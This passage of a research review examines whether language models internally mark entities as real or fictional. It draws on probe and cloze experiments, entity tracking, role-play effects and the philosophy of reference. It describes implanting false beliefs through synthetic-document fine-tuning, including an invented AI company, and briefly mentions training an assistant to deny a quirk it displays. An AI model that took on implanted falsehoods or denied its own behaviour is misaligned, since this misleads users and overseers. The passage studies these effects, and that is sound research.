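| After chat training | 60 | 54 | 51 | 50 |
| Before chat training | 67 | 58 | 52 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 71 | 50 | 51 | 42 |
| After chat training | 58 | 57 | 49 | 47 |
| Before chat training | 66 | 66 | 51 | 45 |

In the untrained Qwen, the probe separated real from invented names by 30.0 points, compared with 87.4 on the cloze. Its AUROC for ranking real entities above both kinds of non-existent ones was 0.84. The activations evidently contain some information about whether such statements are true, but a perfect probe would show a gap of 100 points. The comparison also favors the cloze, because its wordings were chosen to give a large gap.

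The two tests gave different results for the effect of training. On the cloze, Qwen's confidence in real things held steady, while the score for invented names rose 53 points. On the probe, the score for real things fell 16 points and the score for invented names rose only 5.

Part of the trained Qwen model's apparent loss of belief in real entities is probably due to the probe becoming less accurate. In the replies the model wrote, over 98 per cent of verdicts on real entities were still that they exist. The probe scores of real and invented names both moved towards 50, as they would if the probe had become worse at reading the model. The researchers had fitted the probe to the untrained model's activations, which further training can shift. When they checked it on the unrelated facts, its AUROC fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90 under the system prompts used in the cloze, but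 stayed close to 0.98 with no chat formatting.

The results for Llama are clearer. After training, PRISM-4 and its maker scored 57 on the probe, almost the same as real entities at 58. Unrelated invented names scored 47 on the probe, but 71 per cent on the cloze. The probe also ranked real entities above non-existent ones nearly as well as before training, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.84. Llama's activations still distinguished the company in its training data from companies and places that were not, even though its answers treated both as real.

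### Whether implanted beliefs look like real ones

The Llama result for PRISM-4 agrees with earlier work on implanted facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs of varying plausibility and tested whether these behaved like genuine knowledge. One was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A much less plausible one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

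One study compared three methods of getting a model to believe an invented claim: putting the claim in the prompt, editing the weights that store a particular fact, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Only fine-tuning on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that held up under argument and whose representations, when measured with probes, resembled those of true statements. When the claim came only from a persuasive prompt, the model used it in its reasoning, but its activations for the claim still differed from those for real knowledge.

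Plausibility made a large difference. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and their activations could still be distinguished from those of genuine knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text stating it.

Most of these claims are about things that exist, such as gravity and concrete, so Slocum and colleagues did not test whether a model can come to represent an invented thing as real. Their results suggest that PRISM-4 was easy to implant because nothing a model has learned rules out another AI company. Harry Potter's existence would contradict much of what a model has learned, so his 55 per cent probably reflects a shallower change. The written replies support this. In Qwen, known fiction scored 53 per cent on the cloze but 30 per cent in replies that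 gave a verdict, while invented names scored about the same on both, at 60 and 58 per cent.

### Twenty-five models with one false fact each

Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler version of the cloze on Qwen3-8B, with three wordings and no length adjustment. They used matched pairs, so a difference between the groups can't come from comparing, say, rivers with people. They trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, and averaged the results.

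| Entities | Model | Separation | Score for real | Score for non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | Untrained | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| Known fiction | One false fact | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.063 |
| Invented | Untrained | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Invented | One false fact | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |

After training, invented names were again more likely to be judged real, while judgements of real entities hardly changed. Judgements of known fictional entities changed far less than in the PRISM-4 experiments, possibly because there were fewer training documents and they did not centre on an invented company.

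The real partners of the invented names, such as the Cumbrian village of Ravenglass and the spice asafoetida, are less famous than those of the fictional ones. Their average was already slightly lower before training, at 0.946, and it rose a little afterwards. Twenty-four names are too few to conclude much about obscure entities, but the small rise is relevant to the question of what the training changed.

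Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on a mix of ordinary conversations and documents about 1,025 claims, most of them false, stating the relevant claim in the prompt before each document. This model was trained on far more falsehoods than any of the others, yet its separation of real from invented names was 0.842. As with the document tag, giving the model a way to tell when the false material applies seems to protect its other judgements.

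### A changed status or a changed habit of answering

The spread to unrelated names has two main possible explanations. The model may have something like a shared representation of existence for different kinds of entity, and training may have shifted many non-existent ones towards "real". That would be good evidence for an existence marker, since one change would have affected wizards, rivers and companies together. Or the model may only have become more likely to answer "real", without any change in how it represents the entities.

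Sutradhar and Roger say that subtracting one group's score from the other's cancels a general preference for the word "real". This is true only if the preference adds the same amount to both scores, and real entities near 100 per cent can barely rise. Suppose training multiplied the odds of "real" by 65 for every name. An invented name would go from 0.8 to 34 per cent, and a real one from 94.6 to 99.9 per cent. The separation would fall from 0.938 to about 0.66, close to the 0.620 they measured, even though the model would rank every name as before. The same change would take known fiction from 0.2 to about 11 per cent, which is higher than the measured 6 per cent but still small.

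The wording of the questions makes it hard to rule out that a model has come to prefer the word "real", or the first option, and so appears to judge more entities real. In all seven questions that Nutter and colleagues kept, "real" is the answer that affirms existence, and it comes first whenever a question names both options. Asking "Is X fictional or real?" would be an easy check.

A second round of training also suggests that answers can shift as a group. In one version, the researchers trained the PRISM-4 models on conversations in which the assistant displays its peculiarity but denies having one. In the Qwen models that had received the documents after the chat stage, the rate of "real" judgements then fell from 59 to 14 per cent for invented names and from 52 to 18 per cent for known fiction, but also from 95 to 41 per cent for PRISM-4 and its maker and from 90 to 74 per cent for real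 entities. Yet the probe ranked real entities above non-existent ones with an AUROC of 0.91, better than in the untrained model. A single internal status seems unlikely to have produced both results.

A preference for one word can't be the whole explanation, though, because multiplying the odds for every name should have pushed Qwen's real entities above 99 per cent, and they fell from 93 to 90. The models also asserted that invented things exist in free-form replies, where they could withhold a verdict, which the cloze cannot record. Llama trained after the chat stage gave a verdict in 71 per cent of replies about invented names, and 65 per cent of those verdicts were that the thing exists, so nearly half of all its replies affirmed the existence of something invented. The grafted Llama gave a verdict in only 32 per cent of replies, and 5 per cent of those were affirmative. (The paper's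 text assigns the 71 and 32 per cent the other way round, but that does not fit its other totals.)

There is also some evidence of a change inside the models before they answer. Sutradhar and Roger used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a model's middle layers into the words those activations favour. Just after a model had read a claim, they counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". For false claims, the average count was 0.534 in the original model. In models trained on one false fact, the average was 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts they had not been trained on. Training on one falsehood thus weakened the internal response to others by about two fifths. The test used false claims rather than names of non-existent things, but a greater readiness to say "real" would not explain the drop.

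A third possibility fits much of this evidence without requiring an existence marker. Before training on invented facts, a model may treat an unfamiliar name as probably invented. Training on thousands of documents that discuss unfamiliar companies and people in a factual tone could teach it that unfamiliar names often belong to real things. This would explain why invented names gained more than known fiction in both studies, but it does not explain the Harry Potter result.

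If a trained model has stopped treating unfamiliarity as a sign that something doesn't exist, it should also be more likely to accept obscure real names, such as the Wampool, for the same reason that it accepts the invented name Brindlemoor. The existing tests can't check this prediction.

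## What changes inside a model when the text is a story

Real people appear in stories, as Napoleon does in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, and fictional people come up in ordinary conversation, as when tourists in London ask the way to Sherlock Holmes's house. The status of an entity and the kind of text around it can therefore vary separately, and a model has to deal with both.

Philosophers make the same distinction for people's assertions. *About the Unreal* (2025) notes that fiction can include real people, such as Nelson in an alternative history where he loses the Battle of Trafalgar. It also argues that "Superman is strong" has to be read relative to a fictional context, although in our own world the comics do describe him as strong.

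### One address in three contexts

The question "Who lives at 221B Baker Street?" has different good answers in different places.

| Where someone asks | Good answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A quiz on Conan Doyle's stories | Sherlock Holmes | facts from training |
| A new story in which Holmes has let his rooms to a Mrs Pell | Mrs Pell | facts from the story |
| A message from a courier with a parcel for Holmes | Nobody called Holmes, because he is fictional | Holmes's status, and the fact that the courier means the real London |

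Holmes is fictional in all three cases, so an existence marker for him should have the same value each time. The answer changes because each question is about a different world. The model has to work out which world from the surrounding text, and an existence marker can't identify it. The fictional statements in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* belong to the first row, since the paper pairs a fictional drug with a disease only if the fictional source says the drug treats it.

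In the second row, nothing from training points to Mrs Pell. The model has to learn about her from the story itself.

### How a model keeps track of what a text describes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such temporary knowledge in two older models, BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which reads a whole passage, and a separate part that writes the continuation. Some passages described beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Others came from a text adventure game. If a player takes the only item in a chest, the chest becomes empty, even if no sentence mentions this.

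The researchers trained linear probes to read such facts from the vectors for each object. In T5, the probes got every fact right for 96.9 per cent of the entities in the game and 75.5 per cent of the beakers. But always guessing an entity's most common final state scored 81.8 per cent in the game, and guessing that nothing had changed scored 62.7 per cent for the beakers. Kim and Schuster later found that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases, according to Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*.

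Li and colleagues' editing experiment is better evidence. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, then drained one beaker in the first text and a different one in the second. An encoder reads in both directions, so its vectors for a beaker's opening description can reflect that the beaker is empty by the end. The researchers took the vectors from the first text and replaced those for the beaker drained in the second text with the second text's vectors for it. Of the instructions that T5 then wrote, 75.4 per cent fitted a situation in which both beakers were empty, although neither text described one. With the unedited vectors, only 37.9 and 29.1 per cent did.

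Most current models process text only from left to right, and they seem to keep a less complete record of where things are. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama 13B, a model for writing code, descriptions of seven boxes followed by changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". They then trained probes on the model's activations at the last token before the answer. The probes predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 50. Their accuracy at predicting which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30 per cent, where guessing gives about 12.

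The model evidently gathers the relevant facts once the question shows which box matters, rather than updating a complete inventory as it reads. It marks a removed object with a tag that suppresses that object in every box instead of just one, which leads to errors. If models treat stories the same way, a model asked for Mrs Pell's address would look back to the sentence that gave it, rather than consult a record it had been keeping about her.

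Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether language models keep track of where objects are in short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the model should assign a higher probability to her later taking the photo from the bag than from a drawer. Pythia models with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people, who chose the right continuation 79.3 per cent of the time. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes.

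The researchers also replaced the objects with invented words, such as "pothlard" for "postcard", or with things that cannot be put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. The models gave the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower, so the change clearly affected their predictions, yet accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. A model can therefore track a thing it learned nothing about in training, whether or not the thing exists. This means that when a model follows an entity through a story, that is not evidence that it represents the entity as real.

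### The story's facts against the world's

Mrs Pell's address conflicts with what the model has learned about Holmes. In most such conflicts, models follow the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which models given fluent passages that contradicted their training followed the passages 96 per cent of the time. In the paper's own tests with a single passage, four of five models followed the passage in at least 94 per cent of cases, with little difference between low- and high-certainty facts.

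These figures don't show that the models understood the passages as fiction or supposition. The same paper describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who put unrelated passages before questions that models could otherwise answer. In over 60 per cent of cases, the models did not give the answer they had learned. A model that gives so much weight to the text before a question would also answer "Mrs Pell" if the story were a false news report.

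Openly hypothetical statements test this better. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) uses sentences such as "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", which leave the answer open. Models sometimes answered with the euro, which is right in the real world but has no support in the text. More often they ignored the hypothetical wording, which accounted for about half of all errors on texts that did not simply assert something. The models are now old, but the distinction still matters for fiction, because a reader has to keep track of both what a story says and that it is fiction.

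Familiar content also makes a task easier. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on factual and fictitious versions of the same reasoning tasks. When the models had to extract an answer that differed between the versions, all nine did worse with the fictitious content, six of them significantly. *SynthWorlds* (2025) measures this kind of advantage as P(real) − P(synthetic), the difference between a model's scores on two collections of documents that match except for the names in them. The synthetic names are new to the model, so the difference provides little evidence about the effect of fictional status.

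Some older models could recognize fiction but did not use this ability when answering questions about it. *Shared Imagination* (2024) asked models about made-up content and added a fifth answer option to show whether they noticed that it was fictional. When the questions came with a made-up paragraph, the models chose this option much less often than they identified the paragraph as fictional when asked directly. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024), only two of nine models gave answers consistent enough to suggest a somewhat reliable picture of the real world, which an author needs to change that world for a story. The four models that wrote stories about unicorns all used the same plot, in which unicorns do not exist until someone finds one deep in the jungle.

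### Playing a role and telling a story

A story might also change how a model represents claims about the real world while the story remains in the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a linear probe to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and read the activations once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". For a set of questions, they calculated:

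margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question about sound adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher.

When a prompt announced "opposite day" and gave a few reversed answers, the margin of the first version of the probe became negative, so the probe may have been detecting which answer was expected of the model. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, to find a direction that matched the facts with or without the opposite-day prompt.

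They then placed long conversations before the questions. In one, the model appears to discuss its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the results were similar when it wrote its own replies about consciousness. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's accuracy on the questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

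Stories had a much weaker effect. In these tests, a user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun. It changed more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious, but still far less than after the role-play conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the role the model is playing. In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin rises and falls depending on whose turn it is. A lasting change in what the model has learned could not reverse so quickly. The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

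The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fictional framing, because the conversations ran over several turns and the model made the claims in its own voice, while each story was a single reply. The comparison also included only two stories. A better control would put the same conversation inside a story, as lines spoken by a character. The readings came after the answer, so they don't show whether the direction affects which answer the model gives.

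If the result also holds for names, a model that has just told a user a Holmes story should still represent Holmes as fictional when the courier asks about the parcel, but a model playing Dr Watson might not. Researchers looking for an existence marker would therefore have to test it during role-play as well as on isolated questions. If the marker changed for Holmes whenever the model spoke as Watson, it would track what the current speaker believes is real.

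### What a character should not know

Role-play also requires a model to withhold facts. A model playing a Victorian detective should not reveal facts about a film star born a century later. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some questions asked whether the character knew of something from a later period or another world, and the right answer was always "No". Others asked for a concrete fact about the same thing, and the right choice was to decline to answer. The table gives the results as percentages.

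| Model | Says the character does not know it | Declines the factual question | Says "No" but answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 |

Most of the models correctly identified the limits of a character's world when asked about them, but often gave answers that violated those limits when asked for a fact. The two questions came in separate runs, and the factual one was multiple choice. That format resembles an exam, so it may have led the models to answer as themselves instead of as the character.

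Han and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts and fail to suppress them. To check this, they took the correct answers about things from another world and asked the model a related question while it played the target itself. Five of the six models passed in 78 to 100 per cent of these cases. But for GPT-4o, the check covers only 60 answers. If all the models received the same questions, the published rates imply that GPT-4o answered at least 370 such questions after recognizing the limit, so most of its answers were wrong, which a failure to suppress knowledge can't explain.

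The test comes close to measuring whether models confuse two fictional worlds, for instance by giving Holmes a friend from *Harry Potter*. But its main results don't separate out the pairs in which both sides are fictional. They also mostly concern what a character may know, and a model could stay within that limit and still mix up the facts of two novels.

### Features labelled "fictional characters"

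If a model represents which world a text is about, or which entities are fictional, sparse autoencoders might find features for this. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, lists one in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B that a language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled as being about the development of fictional characters and their relationships. The feature is active on about one token in 365 and raises the probability of words such as "characters", "fictional" and "protagonist". These words are typical of book reviews and plot summaries, and novelists seldom call the people in their novels characters, so the feature probably responds to discussion of fiction rather than to fiction itself.

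Another label, for a feature in the early OpenAI model GPT-2 Small, is less reliable. GPT-3.5 wrote the label, which Neuronpedia lists as "fictional characters and elements in texts". But the feature is active on about one token in 12 of ordinary web text, which is far too often for fictional characters, and it mainly promotes word endings such as "ized" and "ization".

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three models for components that become more active as a text becomes more narrative. They scored narrativity from 1 to 5 by averaging three qualities: people who act and feel, a clear sequence of events, and a world the reader can imagine. In Gemma 2 2B, 2,529 features correlated with this score at 0.5 or higher.

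When the researchers switched these features off and asked for stories, the score for people who act and feel fell by 1.86 points, compared with 0.36 for random sets of features of the same size. When they switched off only the features most closely tied to that quality in Llama 3.1 8B and asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the model wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to explain the steps. The features evidently help to produce a story, but they don't indicate whether the people in it exist, since a true account of a bicycle accident is also a story.

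Liu and colleagues also found that Neuronpedia's labels are unreliable. One Gemma feature had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, but its label was "punctuation and sentence endings". Still, classifiers that used only the text of the labels did better than chance at predicting which of the three qualities a feature followed most closely.

Four short sentences could separate the possible meanings of a "fictional characters" feature. The table shows where each kind of feature should be active.

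| Sentence | Narrative style | Discussion of fiction | Fictional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes put down his pipe and went to the window. | yes | no | yes |
| Napoleon put down his pen and went to the window. | yes | no | no |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. | no | no | yes |
| Conan Doyle revised his characters for the new edition. | no | yes | no |

Researchers should read the feature at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence. They would need many sentences of each kind, with equally familiar real and fictional names. If the feature passed, they would still need a steering test to show that the model uses it.

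### What novels added to BERT

Models learn about stories partly from novels in their training data. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) measured the effect of these novels by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels.

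The version trained partly on fiction correctly guessed 66 per cent of hidden words in novels that neither version had seen, compared with 54 per cent for the other. It typically gave the right word about twice the probability that the other version did, a gain of 1.03 bits per word. On new Wikipedia articles it did slightly worse overall, at 63 per cent compared with 65, but it was better at about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "know" and "something".

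The literary scholar Catherine Gallagher argues that fiction depends above all on the proper name, which seems to refer to a particular person but refers to nobody. Roland and So therefore expected names to matter, but found that the gains were in pronouns. To predict "she" or "him", a model has to keep track of a person the text has already introduced. Novels require this often, usually for characters who appear in no other text. Training on novels may therefore be one source of the entity tracking that Drożdż and Heilbron found in later models.

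The version trained on novels was worse at some names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which its performance fell most. This may be because it had a quarter less Wikipedia text from which to learn the names of real people, which is a simpler explanation than fictional Michelles interfering with what it learned about real ones.

Roland and So also had both versions generate sentences and examined a sample of fifty. The Wikipedia version wrote about elections, bird nests and chart positions. About half of the sentences from the version trained on novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought. Training on novels clearly affected how the model wrote about people, but the experiment did not test whether it could tell invented people from real ones.

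## What the findings say about reference without causal contact

When a language model writes "Napoleon", we can ask whether the word refers to Napoleon, as it does in a history book, and whether anything inside the model represents him as real. These two questions can have different answers. Philosophers of language have mostly argued about whether the model's words refer, but probes, latents and questions about existence give evidence only about what the model represents.

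| | The model treats the bearer as real | The model treats the bearer as unreal |
|---|---|---|
| The word refers | Napoleon | the River Wampool, if the model wrongly calls it fictional |
| The word does not refer | PRISM-4, after training on documents about this invented AI system | Sherlock Holmes |

A model that writes "The Wampool is a fictional river" has made a mistake about a real river in Cumbria. It could not make that mistake unless its word "Wampool" referred to the river, so a word can refer even when the model represents the thing it names as unreal.

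### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who texts the same sentence. The sentence is false because Kurt Gödel, not Giuseppe Peano, proved that result. Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

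Luke has just read the name for the first time, in an article whose only sentence is false. He could not tell Peano from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Since the message is false, something other than his beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

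The philosopher Saul Kripke found this connection in the history of the name. Someone names a person or thing, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. A later use refers to whatever the chain leads back to, even if the speaker is wrong about nearly everything else. Hilary Putnam added that speakers also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them calls an elm a beech, they have still said something false, because they use "beech" for whatever trees experts call beeches.

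A model trained on the article that Luke read would receive a name, not just a sequence of letters, because the article's writer used it at the end of a chain leading back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the model's word can refer to Peano even though the model has no experience with him. For them, the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They take its ordinary use of language as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

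A speaker may also need certain intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this requirement, on which Luke must intend "Peano" to pick out whoever fits his beliefs, because he would then refer to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the name as the community does. Young children seem to have this intention without being able to explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it.

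In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch makes a stronger claim. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours, but argues that the names they produce still refer to the same things as when we use them. On his account, training passes on the reference that names already have in the training text. He extends the argument to many general terms.

Other philosophers dispute Koch's reasoning even where they share some of his optimism. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) objects that his strategy is needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it against an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names do not connect to human chains of communication, although its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

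If the causal-historical view is right, a feature for known entities is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In Gemma and Llama, the latent for unknown entities was active on more than half of the titles in a set of real new songs. A user who types one of these titles still gives the model a name with a history, so the model's reply can be about that song even if it is false. A feature for known entities could also be active on a familiar name that has no bearer. An existence marker would not be necessary either, because Luke's word would still refer to Peano even if Luke came to believe that logicians had made Peano up.

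### Neptune and Vulcan

Some names can't be traced back to a real person or thing. In *Speaking of Nothing* (1974), the philosopher Keith Donnellan considers a child who believes in Santa Claus. If we leave aside the historical Saint Nicholas and trace the name back through the child's parents and the people who taught it to them, we reach people telling a story. Donnellan calls this kind of ending a block. On his account, "Santa Claus does not exist" is true because the history of people's attempts to refer with the name ends in a block.

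Two predictions by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier are closely matched examples. In 1846 he used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory, and proposed that unseen matter closer to the Sun was responsible. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen a planet crossing the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity.

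Philosophers usually simplify this history by supposing that Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had identified it. In this version, he introduced "Neptune" and "Vulcan" each as a name for whatever was disturbing a known planet. He could have been in the same state of mind both times, even though the history of "Neptune" leads back to a planet and the history of "Vulcan" ends in a block.

One can make the argument exact for a language model. Suppose developers train a model on everything written up to the end of 1860. In another possible world, a small planet really does orbit inside Mercury, but people there have written exactly the same words up to that date, and developers train a model on them too. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives the formula for the training signal at each step. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), and the next token in the text is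 y, then the error L changes with the token's score z as follows:

∂L/∂zᵥ = p(v) − 1 if v = y, and p(v) otherwise

A planet can affect this signal only by affecting which token comes next, and the text is the same in both worlds. If the developers start with the same weights and process the text in the same order, they will produce identical models. The activations for "Vulcan" will then be identical, even though the name refers to a planet in the other world but to nothing in ours.

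The activations alone therefore cannot determine whether the name refers. The models could still have an existence marker. It might classify Vulcan as existing, which would be right in one world and wrong in the other. The marker would represent the best conclusion from the available text, much as Le Verrier's opinion did.

A current model is trained on text written after astronomers gave up on Vulcan, so it may represent the two planets differently. But "Vulcan" already failed to refer in 1860, and later writers' change of opinion about the planet did not affect how the name was introduced.

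Researchers could use this history to test for an existence marker. They could train a model only on text from before 1870, check whether it represents Vulcan and Neptune similarly, and then continue training on later astronomy texts. An existence marker should change for Vulcan but not for Neptune. The researchers would have to exclude text about *Star Trek*, because its fictional planet Vulcan is much more famous than the one astronomers proposed.

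### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that a name's history matters but deny that it is enough. They point out that Kripke himself set a condition on learning a name, which is that the learner must intend it to refer to whatever the previous speaker meant by it. If someone hears the name Napoleon and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name has reached them through the usual chain, but they now use it for the aardvark and not the emperor. The person's intention best explains the change.

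Ambiguous words provide another argument. Suppose Sita thinks that a flying mammal is stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though every listener has good reason to interpret it differently.

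An implicit intention is a connection between a speaker's internal concept and what she says, and it doesn't require her to think explicitly about language. Someone who learns about Peano from a website acquires a concept of him, which explains how she uses his name. If she later called an aardvark Peano, a different concept would have to explain what she says about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these implicit intentions. They doubt that a model can represent its vectors as standing for words, because training teaches it to predict tokens and similar architectures can process images or protein data. They also argue that a model gives "bat" the same vector whichever meaning is relevant, and has a single vector for the name Muhammad although millions of people share it.

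The objection about vectors holds only for the first stage of processing. In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from the text before it, which is how Llama 2 separates Georgia the country from the American state. A model can therefore have different internal states for two uses of the same name, and those states can affect what it writes next. This meets much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require when they distinguish a concept of the logician from a concept of the aardvark, but not all of it, because a system could distinguish the two uses without intending to follow anyone else's use of the name.

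Researchers could test part of this by telling a model that a user's aardvark is called Napoleon and then asking about both the animal and the emperor. If they find a state that separates the two uses of the name, they could alter it and see whether the model attributes the emperor's victory at Austerlitz to the aardvark.

An intention to borrow a name does not depend on an existence marker. A historian who doubts that Homer existed can still use his name as other scholars do. But a marker could help to separate sincere use from pretence. Le Verrier was trying to refer to a real planet, while Conan Doyle knew that he had made Holmes up. A model that used an internal marker to decide which names to present as real would have something closer to the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack.

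They argue that readers supply the apparent meaning of a model's output. When a model answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we assume it means the animal because this makes the answer relevant and informative. They call this ersatz meaning, and accept that people can learn from it. On their view, an invented citation makes no false claim, strictly speaking, but a reader who trusts it may still form a false belief.

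### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière set conditions for reference that apply to a model's internal states as well as its words. As Rhee summarises their view, a state refers only if it has the right causal and informational relation to something in the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. A state can meet these conditions without direct contact with the thing, but not through relations between words alone.

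The condition about function excludes information that is present by accident. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare a probe to a device that reads ripples in a pond. If someone throws block letters into the water, a powerful enough device might recover the word the letters spell, but the pond does not represent the word. A fuel gauge has the function of showing how much fuel is in a tank, so it can show the wrong level.

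It is hard to say what functions training gives a language model's states. Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for using information about text, and information about the world helps only where the text reflects it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, read Coelho Mollo and Millière as holding that current models acquire reference mainly through human feedback, because people who prefer true answers give the model a standard that concerns the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this feedback also seem to produce meaningful text.

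On this view, an existence marker would matter directly, because its function could be to carry information about whether named things exist. To establish that function, researchers would need to find out why training produced the marker. If it developed because it helped to predict the word "fictional", its function would concern how people write. It would more plausibly represent existence itself if it developed because people corrected false claims about existence. The features for known entities may instead serve to indicate whether the model can answer.

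The view also has to explain empty names. The planet Vulcan does not exist, so it cannot be the source of any information. A defender could reply that the model's state for Vulcan belongs to a type that has the function of carrying information about planets, even though this particular state fails to do so. Similarly, a damaged heart can have the function of pumping blood without being able to pump it.

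### Words and the people who use them

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen by denying that words refer. On their internalist view, words are more like instructions to the mind, and people refer to things by using words in suitable sentences. The word "lion" refers to nothing by itself, but a speaker can use "that lion" to refer to an animal. They also argue that names suit the causal-historical view unusually well. A chain of uses might lead back from "Peano" to a man, but it is unclear what the chain for "democracy" would lead back to, or where "here" is when a model uses it.

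Empty names cause little trouble for an internalist. We can understand a sentence about the previous emperor of Kansas announcing a mixtape without assuming that Kansas had an emperor. We understand sentences about Holmes and Vulcan the same way we understand sentences about Peano, by connecting them to our own picture of the world.

Internalism makes it harder to explain how a model's output can be false. Baggio and Murphy accept that if "Peano" in a biography written by a model does not refer to Peano, we can't straightforwardly say that the biography is wrong about where he taught. As one solution, they consider counting the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of our linguistic community.

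They also ask how we know, when Luke's message arrives, that a fault in our own phone didn't produce it. We would see the same letters and understand them the same way, so they conclude that the difference between Luke and the ants is in our own minds. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that if we discovered such a fault, we would stop saying that Luke had made a mistake about Peano. The origin of the message evidently matters to us, even when the letters and our first interpretation of them stay the same.

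Baggio and Murphy also claim that current models lack the cognitive systems needed to give most expressions their meaning. An existence marker that worked for rivers, people and companies, and affected what a model said about them, would be evidence of at least one part of such a system. It would not show that the model had intentions to communicate, which they consider necessary too.

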